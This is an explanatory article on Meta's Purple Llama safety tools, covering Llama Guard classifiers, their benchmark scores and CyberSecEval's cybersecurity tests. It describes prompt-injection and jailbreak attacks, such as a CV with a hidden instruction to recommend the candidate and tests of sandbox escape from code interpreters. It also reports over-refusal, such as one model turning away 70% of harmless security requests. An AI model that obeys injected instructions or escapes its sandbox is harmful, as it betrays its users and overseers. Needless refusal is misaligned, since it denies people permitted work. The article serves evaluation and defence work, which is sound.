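# Purple Llama: Meta's open safety tools for Llama models

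## The project: launch, reasons, partners and present standing

Purple Llama is a collection of free safety tools for large language models, the AI systems that write text in reply to text. Meta launched it on 7 December 2023 as a companion to Llama, its own family of language models. It now calls the tools "Llama Protections". Some are filters that developers place around a model, and the rest are tests of what a model will do, or can do, in cybersecurity.

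Llama models are open-weight, so anyone can download, run and alter their trained parameters. They had been downloaded more than 100 million times by the launch, according to Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023). Because Meta cannot see what happens on other people's machines, it could not protect those copies as a company protects a chatbot it hosts, and could only give developers tools to protect them.

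The launch introduced Llama Guard, a model that checks what users ask and what a chatbot answers, and CyberSecEval, a set of tests of cybersecurity risk. They joined the Responsible Use Guide, a handbook Meta had published with Llama 2 in July 2023. The guide already advised developers to filter everything that goes into or comes out of a model, and Llama Guard gave them a ready-made filter.

The name comes from security work, according to Meta's *Introducing Purple Llama for Safe and Responsible AI Development*. A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses, a blue team defends it, and purple teaming combines both. CyberSecEval is roughly the red half of the project, and Llama Guard is the blue half.

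Meta promised permissive licences. The CyberSecEval tests and Code Shield, a later filter for insecure code, fully fit that description because they carry the MIT licence, a short standard text that allows almost any use. The models carry Meta's own Llama community licences, according to the licence table in the project's repository, which Ecosyste.ms' *meta-llama/PurpleLlama* reproduces. These also allow research and commercial use, but with conditions. The Llama 2 licence, which covers the first Llama Guard, incorporates a list of prohibited uses, as Meta (2023) told the organisers of that year's AI Safety Summit in the UK.

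### The basic terms, in one example

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website. The customer's message is the prompt, and the chatbot's answer is the response. The pharmacy adds two safeguards, or guardrails, which are software outside the main model that can block text. One checks prompts before they reach the model, and the other checks responses before they reach the customer. Both are classifiers, models that sort text into categories, in this case "safe" and "unsafe", using a taxonomy, which is a list of the kinds of harm to look for. If a customer asks how many painkillers would be fatal, the first safeguard flags the prompt under self-harm, and the site shows a helpline number. If the customer disguises the question well enough to get past the first safeguard, the second could still catch the response.

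A disguised question of that sort is a jailbreak, a prompt meant to make a model break its safety rules. Prompt injection is a different attack, in which someone hides an instruction in a web page or document, say to send the customer's address to a stranger, and the chatbot reads it and obeys. The customer may be innocent. In *Announcing Purple Llama*, the programmer Simon Willison complained at the launch that Meta had confused the two. He said prompt injection appeared only once, in the Responsible Use Guide, with a description that fits jailbreaks instead. This was a fair complaint about a project devoted to trustworthy models. In 2024 Meta added tests for prompt injection and a filter against it.

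Most claims about filters concern error rates. Suppose the pharmacy's input filter sees 1,000 prompts, of which 50 are harmful, and flags 60, of which 40 are harmful. Its precision, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, is 40 out of 60, or 67%. Its recall, the share of harmful prompts that it flags, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. It has also flagged 20 of the 950 harmless prompts, a false positive rate of about 2%. If the main model then declines another 18 harmless prompts, the chatbot as a whole has turned away 38 of 950, a false refusal rate of 4%, which is the only one of these rates the customer notices. Researchers who have thousands of free-text answers to grade often use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers.

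### Meta's case for giving the tools away

Meta's statements from late 2023 form a single argument, which starts from the cost of building a good safety classifier. The work takes labelled examples, specialist staff and computing power, which a large company has and a small developer mostly lacks. Meta said it wanted to "level the playing field", and a free, pretrained filter does so by giving small developers a classifier they don't have to build themselves.

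Joseph Spisak, who directed product management for generative AI at Meta, told Axios that "there's no real ground truth" in evaluating these models, and that a community had to form to standardise the work (*Meta releases more security guidelines for AI models*, 2023). Nobody can compare results while every developer measures risk with a private test, but a free test that many people run could become the common measure.

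Another reason for the project is openness. In its summit response, Meta argued that thousands of outside contributors find risks in a system sooner than one company does, and help to fix them. They can also adapt the tools, and Meta hoped that developers would customise Llama Guard for their own purposes. Finally, all this should build trust in the people who build on open models.

Some links in the argument are stronger than others. The point about cost is hard to dispute. The one about standards depends on whether Meta's competitors adopt the tests and whether the tests are any good. Inspection helps attackers as well as defenders, since attackers can download Llama Guard and privately try inputs until one gets past it. Meta also had a commercial interest in trust, which it needed if businesses were to build on Llama. That does not make the argument wrong, but people can become more confident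 in open models without the models becoming safer.

Meta also tied the launch to the White House commitments, voluntary promises that leading AI companies made to the US government in July 2023. According to the launch post, CyberSecEval would help address risks named in the commitments by providing measures of cybersecurity risk, a way to count insecure code suggestions, and tools for making models less useful to attackers. The summit response quotes a promise to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" on safety risks and attempts to get round safeguards, which a public test suite fits well. Llama Guard is less closely connected to that promise. The passages Meta quotes cover information sharing, the security of model weights and the reporting of vulnerabilities. None of them requires a company to give away its filters, so Meta went further than they require. The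 promise about weights covers only "proprietary and unreleased" ones, so it stops applying to a model's weights once Meta publishes them.

### Anyone can leave the filters off

The main objection to the project is that developers can leave out its safeguards, and this is factually correct. Llama Guard is a separate program, and a Llama model runs without it. ConductAtlas' *System-Level Protections Recommendation* records that the Llama 4 model card describes the model as unsuited to standalone deployment and recommends Llama Guard, Prompt Guard and Code Shield. Nothing enforces this recommendation. Axios reported on the day of the launch that critics had already called the Responsible Use Guide insufficient against misuse of an open model, and the same complaint applies to a filter that users can choose not to install.

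How serious the objection is depends on who is misbehaving. A customer who tries to jailbreak the pharmacy's chatbot can't remove the filters, because the pharmacy controls them and wants them there. But Llama Guard does not stop someone who runs the model themselves to produce malware. Purple Llama's filters therefore protect well-meaning developers from their users and from poisoned documents, but they do not protect the public from a malicious developer.

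Meta's launch posts do not address malicious developers. The summit response comes closer, with the concession that "not every model or technology is appropriate for open source licences". On that view, preventing misuse depends on the decision to release rather than on the filter, and a model's maker should not publish the weights if the model would be dangerous without filters.

Meta applied this reasoning in August 2026 to Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters. In the model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta rates the model as "moderate or lower risk" for chemical and biological misuse, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Muse Glimmer scored below Kimi K3, which Meta included for context, on all six benchmarks of scientific knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, by 1.7 to 17.4 percentage points. Meta also separately tested the obstacles that hold back real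 attackers, and concluded that the release was unlikely to materially enable new threats. If that is right, it matters much less that people can run the model without added safeguards.

This is the best reply available, though it has limits. It is partly comparative, because a model passes if models at least as capable are already available, so any company that releases a stronger model raises the level of capability that passes. Meta inferred Muse Glimmer's ratings for cyberattacks and loss of control from those of Muse Spark, a more capable related model. The reply also works only for weaker models. Meta could not rule out a high risk of chemical and biological misuse for Muse Wonder, a model from October 2026, without safeguards, and reached "moderate or lower" only with protections in place, according to *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec,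 2026). If a company published the weights of such a model, users could remove every protection outside the weights and try to train away the rest.

### Partners in name and partners in work

The launch announcement named 20 organisations that "will be partnering" on open trust and safety, including Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. The current project page, Meta's *Llama Protections*, repeats the list and adds the data company Snowflake. For most of these partners, neither page describes any specific work.

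A few partnerships have produced work that outsiders can examine. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, drew up a standard taxonomy of hazards, and Meta trained Llama Guard 3 to detect the categories in it. Meta and the security company CrowdStrike developed CyberSOCEval, a benchmark of how well AI systems do the work of a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's networks for attacks. This is the most substantial of the collaborations, since it produced a public test and a research paper.

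There is less evidence for Meta's work with HELM, a suite of language-model evaluations from Stanford University, and Papers with Code, a catalogue of research results. The only support is Meta's own statement, made at the launch and largely repeated today, that it worked with both to build its tests into their benchmarks. Meta points to no resulting leaderboard.

AT&T, Bell Canada and the customer-service software company Zendesk joined later through the Llama Defenders Program, which Meta announced on 29 April 2025 in *Sharing new open source protection tools and advancements in AI privacy* (2025). The programme gives selected organisations security tools, some open and some closed. Meta was working with the three companies to integrate two detectors for AI-generated audio, which can help to expose scam calls. Meta describes a use only at Zendesk. *Enabling AI Defenders* reports that Zendesk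 runs the detector to tell whether a voice is synthetic and might be impersonating a customer or an executive. Meta gives no figures on how well this works, and for the two telephone companies it has announced little more than an intention to integrate the detectors. Other organisations have to apply to Meta for information about the audio detectors, which fits poorly with the argument for openness, although a tool for labelling sensitive documents, announced at the same time, is free for anyone to download.

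### Releases, and where the project stands in late 2026

New tools came in batches, often alongside a new Llama model.

- December 2023: Llama Guard, a filter for prompts and responses, and the first CyberSecEval.
- April 2024: Llama Guard 2, an updated filter; Code Shield, which catches insecure code; and CyberSecEval 2, with new tests of prompt injection.
- July 2024: Llama Guard 3, trained on the MLCommons taxonomy, and Prompt Guard, a detector of jailbreaks and prompt injections.
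- August 2024: *CyberSecEval 3* (2024), which extends the tests to offensive skills such as targeted phishing.
- September 2024: two more versions of Llama Guard 3, a small one and one that also reads images.
- April 2025: Llama Guard 4, a single filter for text and images; Prompt Guard 2, in two sizes; LlamaFirewall, which coordinates several filters; and CyberSecEval 4, which adds tests of defensive skills.
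- September 2025: benchmarks of malware analysis and threat intelligence, added to the repository as part of CyberSecEval 4.

No newer tool has come to light. In March 2026 Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* still described Llama Guard 4 as "our latest safeguard model". The only month-by-month record of later work on the repository comes from Exceeds AI, a service that generates summaries of programmers' contributions, and it covers a single contributor. After the benchmarks of September 2025, it shows a bug fix in October, better error handling in November, and updates to third-party software in January and February 2026. Other people may have done more, but on this evidence the last substantial additions were the filters of April 2025 and the benchmarks of September 2025, followed only by maintenance.

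Meta has not shut the project down. In June 2026 its page on the code-sharing site GitHub listed PurpleLlama as a live repository, whereas the company had archived those for Llama 3 and Code Llama. Some 4,200 users had bookmarked it, up from about 2,900 in early 2025. The repository keeps the old name, but Meta uses "Llama Protections" on its websites, and that name still appeared under "Safety" on its developer site in September 2026. Outside software also continues to support the filters. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* was current in August 2026.

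The model that the tools were meant to accompany has changed. In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark, which developers can use through a paid interface but cannot download. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called this a pivot away from the open-weight strategy. The pivot is not complete, because in August Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with fewer restrictions than Llama's. It is unclear whether Meta has published the weights of Muse Wonder.

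It is also unclear whether any Purple Llama tool runs inside the Muse products. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta's account of safety work on Muse Spark, mentions "guardrails that run at the product level" but does not name them. Meta does still use the same general design. Muse is also the name of a personal assistant that Meta launched in September 2026, and Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, describes separate models and classifiers that inspect the inputs and outputs of the assistant's main model, partly to catch prompt injection. This is the pharmacy's arrangement on a larger scale, except that Meta hosts it and the user cannot switch it off. Some of the people who worked on Purple Llama have also worked on Muse. Cyrus Nikolaidis, who lists Llama Guard, Prompt Guard, LlamaFirewall and CyberSecEval among his team's work, moved to Meta's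 Superintelligence Labs in June 2025 and worked on monitoring for the Muse Spark launch. None of this establishes that the published tools, or descendants of them, do the filtering.

The Llama 4 card recommended three Purple Llama tools by name. Developers using Muse Glimmer have to supply the filters themselves, but its card leaves the choice of filter to them. It "strongly" recommends "additional guardrails", such as human confirmation before irreversible actions.

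## Llama Guard: models that check prompts and responses

Llama Guard is itself a language model. The pharmacy in the earlier example could use it to check both the prompts to its chatbot and the chatbot's responses. Hakan Inan and colleagues at Meta described the first version in *Llama Guard*, a paper from December 2023.

Developers could already use tools made for moderating online comments, such as OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API, but Inan and colleagues thought them a poor fit for chatbots. The tools don't distinguish between a user's question and a chatbot's answer, although users mostly ask for information and chatbots supply it. Each tool also enforces a fixed policy, and developers can't retrain the tool to enforce a different one because they don't have access to the underlying model.

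### One check, step by step

For each check, the developer's software gives Llama Guard a block of text with four parts. The first is the task, which is to look for unsafe content in either the user's messages or the chatbot's. The second is the taxonomy, a numbered list of categories with descriptions, and the third is the conversation. The fourth sets the output format, which is "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if "unsafe", the codes of the violated categories on a second line.

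Llama Guard checks both prompts and responses, and only the wording of its task changes. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot tells the user to go to the zoo and steal one. Llama Guard outputs "safe" for the user's question, since it asks for nothing criminal, and "unsafe" and "O3", the code for criminal planning, for the chatbot's reply. A filter that checked only prompts would have let the exchange through.

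Llama Guard also produces a score. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. "Safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens, so the probability that the first token is "unsafe" works as a score between 0 and 1. The developer chooses the score above which text is blocked. A cautious pharmacy might choose 0.3, while one that worries about annoying its customers might choose 0.8.

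### Training a model to follow the list it is given

Meta built Llama Guard on Llama 2 7B, the smallest Llama 2 model, to keep running costs down. Inan and colleagues took opening messages from a public dataset about harmlessness from the AI company Anthropic. An internal Llama model wrote answers to them, some cooperative and some refusing, and Meta's red team labelled each prompt and response. This produced 13,997 labelled pairs. The researchers randomly assigned three quarters of them to training and the rest to testing.

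The taxonomy had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, criminal planning, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, and suicide and self-harm. The data included 3,915 prompts about criminal planning but only 89 about self-harm. The test set would have held about 22 of the self-harm prompts, which is little evidence for the category that matters most to the pharmacy.

A model that always sees the same six categories in training could memorise them and ignore the list in its input. To prevent this, the researchers varied the list. If a prompt was about stealing a car, for example, in some training examples they deleted categories it did not violate, such as sexual content, and left the correct answer as "unsafe". In others they deleted criminal planning itself and changed the correct answer to "safe", so the model had to use the list to get both right. They also shuffled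 the numbering so that "O3" did not always stand for criminal planning.

Developers can use their own taxonomy without retraining Llama Guard by describing the new categories or adding a few examples of safe and unsafe text for each. If they have labelled data, they can also train the model further. On ToxicChat, a benchmark of real conversations between users and chatbots, Llama Guard needed 20% of the training data to perform about as well as an ordinary Llama 2 7B trained on all of it.

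### What the first results measured

The paper's main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve. A filter with a high threshold flags few prompts and is mostly right about them, so its precision is high and its recall is low. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. The curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and the area under it summarises the trade-off in one number. A perfect filter scores 1, and random guessing scores roughly the share of items that are unsafe, which is about 0.48 for Meta's own prompts. Because that share varies, scores on different datasets can't be compared directly.

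| Test set | Llama Guard | OpenAI's tool | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's responses | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's moderation dataset | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard's large lead on Meta's own data is the weakest evidence that it is the better filter. It was trained on examples from the same source, labeled by the same team under the same definitions, while the other tools were tested on content they weren't built to detect. Criminal planning made up 58% of the unsafe prompts, but OpenAI's tool covered hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence, with no category for crime in general. It also lacked a category for guns and illegal weapons, where it scored 0.035 against Llama Guard's 0.798, mostly because the two tools follow different policies.

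OpenAI's dataset favors OpenAI's tool instead, which scored 0.856 on it. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its own six categories and 0.847 with OpenAI's categories in the input. Adding two to four examples per category raised its score to 0.872, above OpenAI's tool. ToxicChat is the fairest comparison because none of the tools had trained on it, and Llama Guard led OpenAI's tool there by a modest 0.038.

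The paper's appendix also compares Llama Guard with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best general model, at a fixed threshold. On Meta's own test prompts, GPT-4 caught 95% of the unsafe ones without special training, while Llama Guard caught 86%. But GPT-4 raised more false alarms, with a precision of 72% compared with Llama Guard's 88%. The first Llama Guard's main achievement was to come close to commercial tools with a small model that anyone could run and adapt. Meta trained it only on English examples and did not guarantee its performance in other languages.

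### Later versions and a shared taxonomy

*AprielGuard* (2025), a paper on a competing safeguard, reports that Meta built Llama Guard 2 on Llama 3 8B. Meta released Llama Guard 3, built on Llama 3.1 8B, three months later. Its model card, Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, lists eight languages: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai.

The six categories had grown to 14 by then. Thirteen come from MLCommons: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, defamation, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, and elections. Meta added code interpreter abuse, which covers attempts to misuse a tool that lets a chatbot run programs.

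Meta says it moved to the MLCommons list because every safeguard does best on data labelled under its own policy, so scores mean little until developers share one. This problem had spoiled Meta's first comparison. Even with a common taxonomy, Meta warns that judging content about defamation, intellectual property and elections can require current facts that the filter lacks. It recommends more complex systems where those harms matter a lot.

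Meta scores Llama Guard 3 using F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. (The pharmacy's filter, with 67% precision and 80% recall, would have an F1 of 0.73.) On Meta's English test of responses, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.939, compared with 0.877 for Llama Guard 2 and 0.805 for GPT-4. Its false positive rate was 4.0%, compared with 8.1% for Llama Guard 2. On XSTest, a public test of exaggerated caution, Llama Guard 2 and 3 had the same F1, but Llama Guard 3 had fewer false positives.

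The results in other languages are more mixed than Meta suggests in its summary, where it credits Llama Guard 3 with better performance and "much lower false positive rates". F1 ranged from 0.834 in Thai to 0.943 in French. The false positive rate fell in four of the seven languages but rose in French, Portuguese and Spanish, with Spanish going from 0.1% to 2.3%. The biggest improvement was in code interpreter abuse, where Llama Guard 2 wrongly flagged 67% of harmless cases and Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 12.5%.

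Meta released two variants in September 2024. Llama Guard 3 1B, based on Llama 3.2 1B, is small enough to run on a user's own device. It covers the 13 MLCommons categories, according to Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-1B*, but Meta did not optimise it to detect code interpreter abuse. Llama Guard 3 11B-Vision judges text and an image together. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* limits it to one image per prompt, recommends English text, and excludes AI-generated images. Humans or Llama 3.1 405B labelled its training examples, according to Meta's *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision*.

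Llama Guard 4 combines the text and image filters in one 12-billion-parameter model that can take several images at once. Meta derived it from Llama 4 Scout, a "mixture of experts" model. Each mixture-of-experts layer in Scout has one shared sub-network that processes every token and sixteen others that a router chooses between. Meta removed the router and those sixteen sub-networks, then trained the remaining model on safety data. The categories and languages stayed the same, and the code interpreter abuse category applies only to text.

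The model card, which DeepInfra's *Llama-Guard-4-12B* reproduces, gives these scores for filtering responses:

| Test | Recall | False positive rate | Change in recall from Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% | 11% | +4 points |
| Seven other languages | 43% | 3% | −2 points |
| One image | 41% | 9% | +10 points |
| Several images | 61% | 9% | +20 points |

The gain on several images overstates the new model's improvement, because Meta could show its predecessor only the last image. The English row implies that Llama Guard 3 caught 65% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 14% of safe ones. On the test in its own model card, the same model had caught 93% and wrongly flagged 4%. The later test weights every category equally, which may explain part of the drop, and its examples may be harder. Either way, a developer who chose Llama Guard 3 for its published scores could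 have expected much better results than it achieved on the later test.

### What filtering costs

A filter on prompts stops a harmful request before the main model processes it. A filter on responses gives the main model a chance to handle a bad prompt well, for instance by giving a suicidal customer a helpline number, and blocks the answer only if the answer itself is unsafe. In some of Meta's internal tests of Llama Guard 4, filtering prompts cut violations more than filtering responses did, but also raised refusals more.

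Meta measured this trade-off for Llama Guard 3 in *CyberSecEval 3*, its 2024 suite of security tests. Using Llama Guard 3 to check both prompts and responses cut the rate at which Llama 3 405B helped with requests for cyberattacks by 50.4%. For the smaller Llama 3 70B, the rate fell by 53.9%.

The system also refused 10% of borderline requests that it should have answered. With a filter on responses alone, this false refusal rate was 2%. The 50.4% reduction came with the 10% rate, so a developer can't get the full reduction at the lower false refusal rate. All these figures concern cybersecurity, where the borderline requests resemble attacks, so a pharmacy's system would probably refuse a smaller share of ordinary customers' requests.

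Llama Guard 3 did better against code interpreter abuse. It reduced Llama 3 405B's compliance with the test prompts from an already low 1% to zero. Meta's researchers expected that real attackers would still find ways around the filter, and Meta's model cards for Llama Guard 3 and 4 warn of the same weakness.

### Llama Guard against newer safeguards

Researchers still use Llama Guard 4 as a baseline, as in *PGuard*, a November 2026 paper on a new safeguard. But other companies have released open safeguards since 2024, and Llama Guard ranks near the bottom in the largest recent comparison.

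Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 safeguards on 79,331 English prompts from four public datasets in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*. Llama Guard 4 ranked twelfth by recall. The table shows selected results. The last column is calculated from the paper's precision and recall figures and the numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, and does not appear in the paper.

| Safeguard | Parameters | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
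|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard (Alibaba) | 4 billion | 84% | 69% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety (Nvidia) | 8 billion | 77% | 75% | 31% |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 7 billion | 74% | 73% | 33% |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 8 billion | 69% | 77% | 25% |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 2 billion | 45% | 82% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 12 billion | 33% | 79% | 11% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard (OpenAI) | 20 billion | 25% | 81% | 7% |

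Harsh and colleagues rank filters by recall because they consider a missed harm worse than a false alarm. That ranking favours filters that flag many prompts. Qwen Guard came first but flagged nearly half of the harmless prompts, which would make it useless to the pharmacy in that setting.

Qwen Guard can be set to flag less, however, because it has a third label, "controversial", which the researchers had counted as unsafe. When they counted it as safe instead, recall fell to 47% and precision rose to 89%, which implies a false positive rate of about 7%. Qwen Guard then still caught more unsafe content than Llama Guard 4 and raised fewer false alarms, with a third of the parameters. Flagging less therefore doesn't fully explain Llama Guard's low rank.

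The test is biased against Llama Guard in the same way that Meta's 2023 test was biased in its favour. About 85% of the prompts come from one dataset, RealToxicityPrompts, whose labels are based on toxicity scores from the Perspective API. Many of its "unsafe" prompts are profanity or harassment, and the MLCommons taxonomy has no general category for either. Llama Guard caught 12% of the profanity and 19% of the harassment, but 81% of the violence and 82% of the self-harm. Harsh and colleagues suspect that it responds to keywords rather than meaning. That seems unlikely, because a keyword filter should do well on profanity.

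The different definitions don't fully explain Llama Guard's results. Its taxonomy includes hate, yet it caught only 33% of hateful prompts, while Qwen Guard caught 89%. On violence, Qwen Guard reached 98%. The comparison is also limited because it covers only prompts, and all the safe ones come from RealToxicityPrompts. On this evidence, a developer choosing an English prompt filter today should at least try a newer model before Llama Guard 4.

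Some competitors also cover more languages. PolyGuard's training data spans 17, according to *Opir* (2026), about twice Llama Guard's eight. It contains 1.91 million examples, more than a hundred times as many as the first Llama Guard had. Llama Guard 4 has 43% recall outside English, so supporting a language does not guarantee good filtering in it.

Llama Guard can block many harmless messages when its taxonomy covers subjects the chatbot is meant to discuss. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a dataset unrelated to the PolyGuard model described above, tests safeguards against the policies of particular fields. On one small set of harmless legal items, Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 88%, Llama Guard 3 8B 83%, and Llama Guard 2 all of them. The first Llama Guard and ShieldGemma flagged none, although a filter that never flags anything would get the same result. The likely cause of the false flags is the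 category for specialised advice, which covers legal, financial and medical advice and which the first version lacked.

The pharmacy would have the same problem with medical questions. Developers can fix it by deleting or rewriting the category, as Meta's prompt guide explains. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark from August, nonetheless lists Llama Guard 3 and 4 as lacking custom categories, and lists Nvidia's and OpenAI's safeguards as having them. Meta tested the first version on a taxonomy other than its own, but reports no such test in the model cards for Llama Guard 3 8B and Llama Guard 4, so developers who change the list should check the results themselves.

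A filter's speed depends heavily on its size, because it has to read every message it checks. Llama Guard 4 fits on a single GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, but it is larger than most of its rivals. Small filters can perform surprisingly well. Llama Guard 3 1B averages 70.78 on the independent leaderboard GuardBench, almost the same as Google's ShieldGemma 9B at 70.85. In the test by Harsh and colleagues, the half-billion-parameter DuoGuard caught 64% of unsafe prompts, and size did not correlate significantly with recall.

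The image support in Llama Guard 4 is also a burden for developers who only need to filter text. Mozilla.ai's toolkit supports the 1B and 8B versions of Llama Guard 3 but deliberately leaves out Llama Guard 4, and its documentation page *Llama Guard* cites the image-processing software that the newer model requires. *PGuard* avoids a separate filter altogether by taking safety signals from inside the main model. It scores a response every ten tokens as the model writes it, so a developer could stop a harmful answer partway through.

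## CyberSecEval: tests of cybersecurity risks and skills

The first two versions of CyberSecEval mostly measure risks, while version 3 concentrates on skill at attacking and version 4 on skill at defending. No scores for 2026 models appear to have been published for any of these tests.

### Insecure code

Version 1 tests whether a model repeats the security mistakes of human programmers. In *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023) describe the Insecure Code Detector, a program that uses 189 rules to search code in eight programming languages for 50 kinds of weakness. They ran it over a large collection of open-source code and turned the risky lines it found into tests.

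One such line might be a call to the C function strcpy, which copies text without checking that it fits into the space set aside for it. Text that is too long overwrites neighbouring memory, which an attacker may be able to exploit. In an autocomplete test, the model receives the ten lines before the call and continues the code. In an instruction test, another language model first turns the surrounding code into a plain request, such as to write C code that reads a table from a file, and the tested model writes code from it. The model fails either test if the detector finds an insecure practice in its code.

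Seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families failed 30% of the tests on average. To check the detector, the researchers labelled 50 answers per language by hand, and found a precision of 96% and a recall of 79%. Out of 1,000 answers, then, the detector flags 300, of which 96%, or 288, are insecure. Those 288 are 79% of all the insecure answers, so the total is 288 divided by 0.79, or about 365, which puts the true rate at about 36%. This assumes that the labels were right and that the labelled sample represents the answers of all seven models. The precision would be lower for a model that rarely wrote insecure code, because false alarms would make up more of the flags.

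Even the corrected rate does not measure how much insecure code a programmer would get in ordinary work. Every test is based on code in which a human wrote something risky, and the preceding lines may lead a model to do the same. *CyberSecEval 3*, which reuses the tests, describes the prompts as "likely to induce insecure code output". The tests can still show which of two models is more prone to writing insecure code.

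The detector's rules also match patterns in the text of the code, so they can flag a risky function that a programmer has used safely and miss a flaw that depends on the program's logic. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of error. The benchmark uses the same detector to select tests and grade answers, so a weakness that none of the rules describes is left out of the tests and goes undetected in the answers.

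Bhatt and colleagues also concluded that models with better coding skills write more insecure code, but their evidence is weaker than that suggests. CodeLlama-34B-instruct, which they call the most capable coding model they tested, failed 25% of the tests, fewer than the average. They also measured the quality of an answer by its similarity to the original code, which contained the insecure line. A model that wrote a safer version would get a lower quality score, so part of the link between quality and insecurity comes from the scoring.

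Models from 2024 did no better. Llama 3 405B failed 31% of the autocomplete tests and 39% of the instruction tests, compared with 30% and 35% for GPT-4 Turbo. Meta's remedy was Code Shield, a filter that uses the same detector as the tests.

### Requests for help with attacks

The other half of version 1 tests whether models help with cyberattacks. Security specialists wrote fragments of requests and combined them, and a Llama model rewrote the results to vary them. This produced 1,000 prompts, 100 for each of ten categories in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Each tested model answered every prompt three times. Software checked each answer for a refusal. If it found none, a Llama model explained what the answer could mean for an attack, and a Code Llama model judged whether the answer would help an attacker.

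On average, the seven models helped with 53% of the requests according to the paper's summary, or 52% according to its results section. They refused most often when asked about running code on a victim's machine or hiding there. They helped more often with scouting a network, which has many innocent uses.

Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) reported in *CYBERSECEVAL 2* that the average had fallen to 28% by April 2024, which they took as a sign that the industry was paying more attention to the problem. But the two averages cover different sets of models, since the later one includes Llama 3 and Google's Gemini Pro.

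A model can get a perfect score on this test by refusing every question about security. Version 2 therefore adds a false refusal test of prompts that sound suspicious but are harmless, many of them about defending against attacks. Several models refused fewer than 15% of these prompts, but CodeLlama-70B refused 70%. CodeLlama-70B had looked almost as safe as the best models on the attack requests alone, but a security team that chose it for that reason would have found it nearly useless for their own work.

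The compliance rates depend on the judge models. For version 1, Bhatt and colleagues checked 465 answers by hand and found that their method had 94% precision and 84% recall. But whether an answer would help an attacker is a matter of opinion, and they do not report how often two people grading the same answer agreed. In *REFUSAL EVALUATION IN CODING LLMs AND CODE AGENTS*, Young and Moody (2026) reviewed 13 collections of malicious coding prompts, including the first three versions of CyberSecEval, and found no standard measure of agreement between graders for any of them. If specialists often disagree, a judge model that matches one set of human labels is less reliable than its 94% precision suggests. In version 1, Llama models also graded other Llama models, which can introduce bias. Young and Moody cite evidence that a panel of judges from different developers reduces this bias.

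A more serious problem is that the prompts are obviously malicious. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) gave GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro a sample of 100 attack requests from version 2, and the models complied with 45% to 60%. The researchers then wrote 100 prompts about individual steps that attackers take, worded as ordinary technical questions. The models complied with 90% to 99% of these, and their answers were correct 33% to 55% of the time.

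System administrators also ask many of the neutral questions and should get answers, so the high compliance rate is not a fault in the models. But a model with a low score on Meta's test still offers little protection against an attacker who leaves out the motive.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda mainly argue that risk depends not only on a tool's capability but also on whether attackers would adopt it and how much damage it would let them do. They rated chatbots' use as attack assistants a moderate risk at the time, despite the high compliance, because chatbots sped up known techniques but did not enable new ones or let complete beginners carry out whole attacks.

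### Prompt injection and code interpreters

Version 2 introduced tests of prompt injection, a risk for a chatbot like the pharmacy's whenever it reads text from outside. Each test has instructions from the developer, an input that tries to override them, and a question for a judge model. For example, the instructions might contain a password and forbid the model to reveal it, and the judge model then checks whether the password appears in the response. Some inputs come directly from the user, while others are inside a document, such as a CV with a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate. The 251 tests cover 15 techniques.

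The paper gives inconsistent figures for how often the injections worked. The abstract gives 26% to 41% across the models, the results section gives average rates of "17.1% and above", and the conclusion gives 13% to 47%. The conclusion's range may be a mix-up, because the introduction uses it for a different test. *CyberSecEval 3* later reported overall rates of 20% to 40%. At any of these rates, developers could not rely on a model alone to keep to its instructions, and Meta released Prompt Guard to filter out such attacks. The tests use only single messages, so an attacker who kept trying would probably succeed more often.

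The range of 13% to 47% probably comes from the test of code interpreter abuse. This test has 500 prompts in five categories, including attempts to break out of the interpreter's closed environment and attempts to use it against other systems. Models complied with 35% of the prompts on average. A judge model assessed the code but nobody ran it, so the result measures how often models complied, not whether the attacks would have worked.

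### Skill at attacking

Version 2 also tests whether models can exploit a flaw in a program by finding an input that triggers it. The programs are about 100 lines each, and a generator creates most of them at random so that models cannot have memorised the solutions. Most models scored zero on attacks against databases and on basic memory errors. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt this kind of attack and defence.

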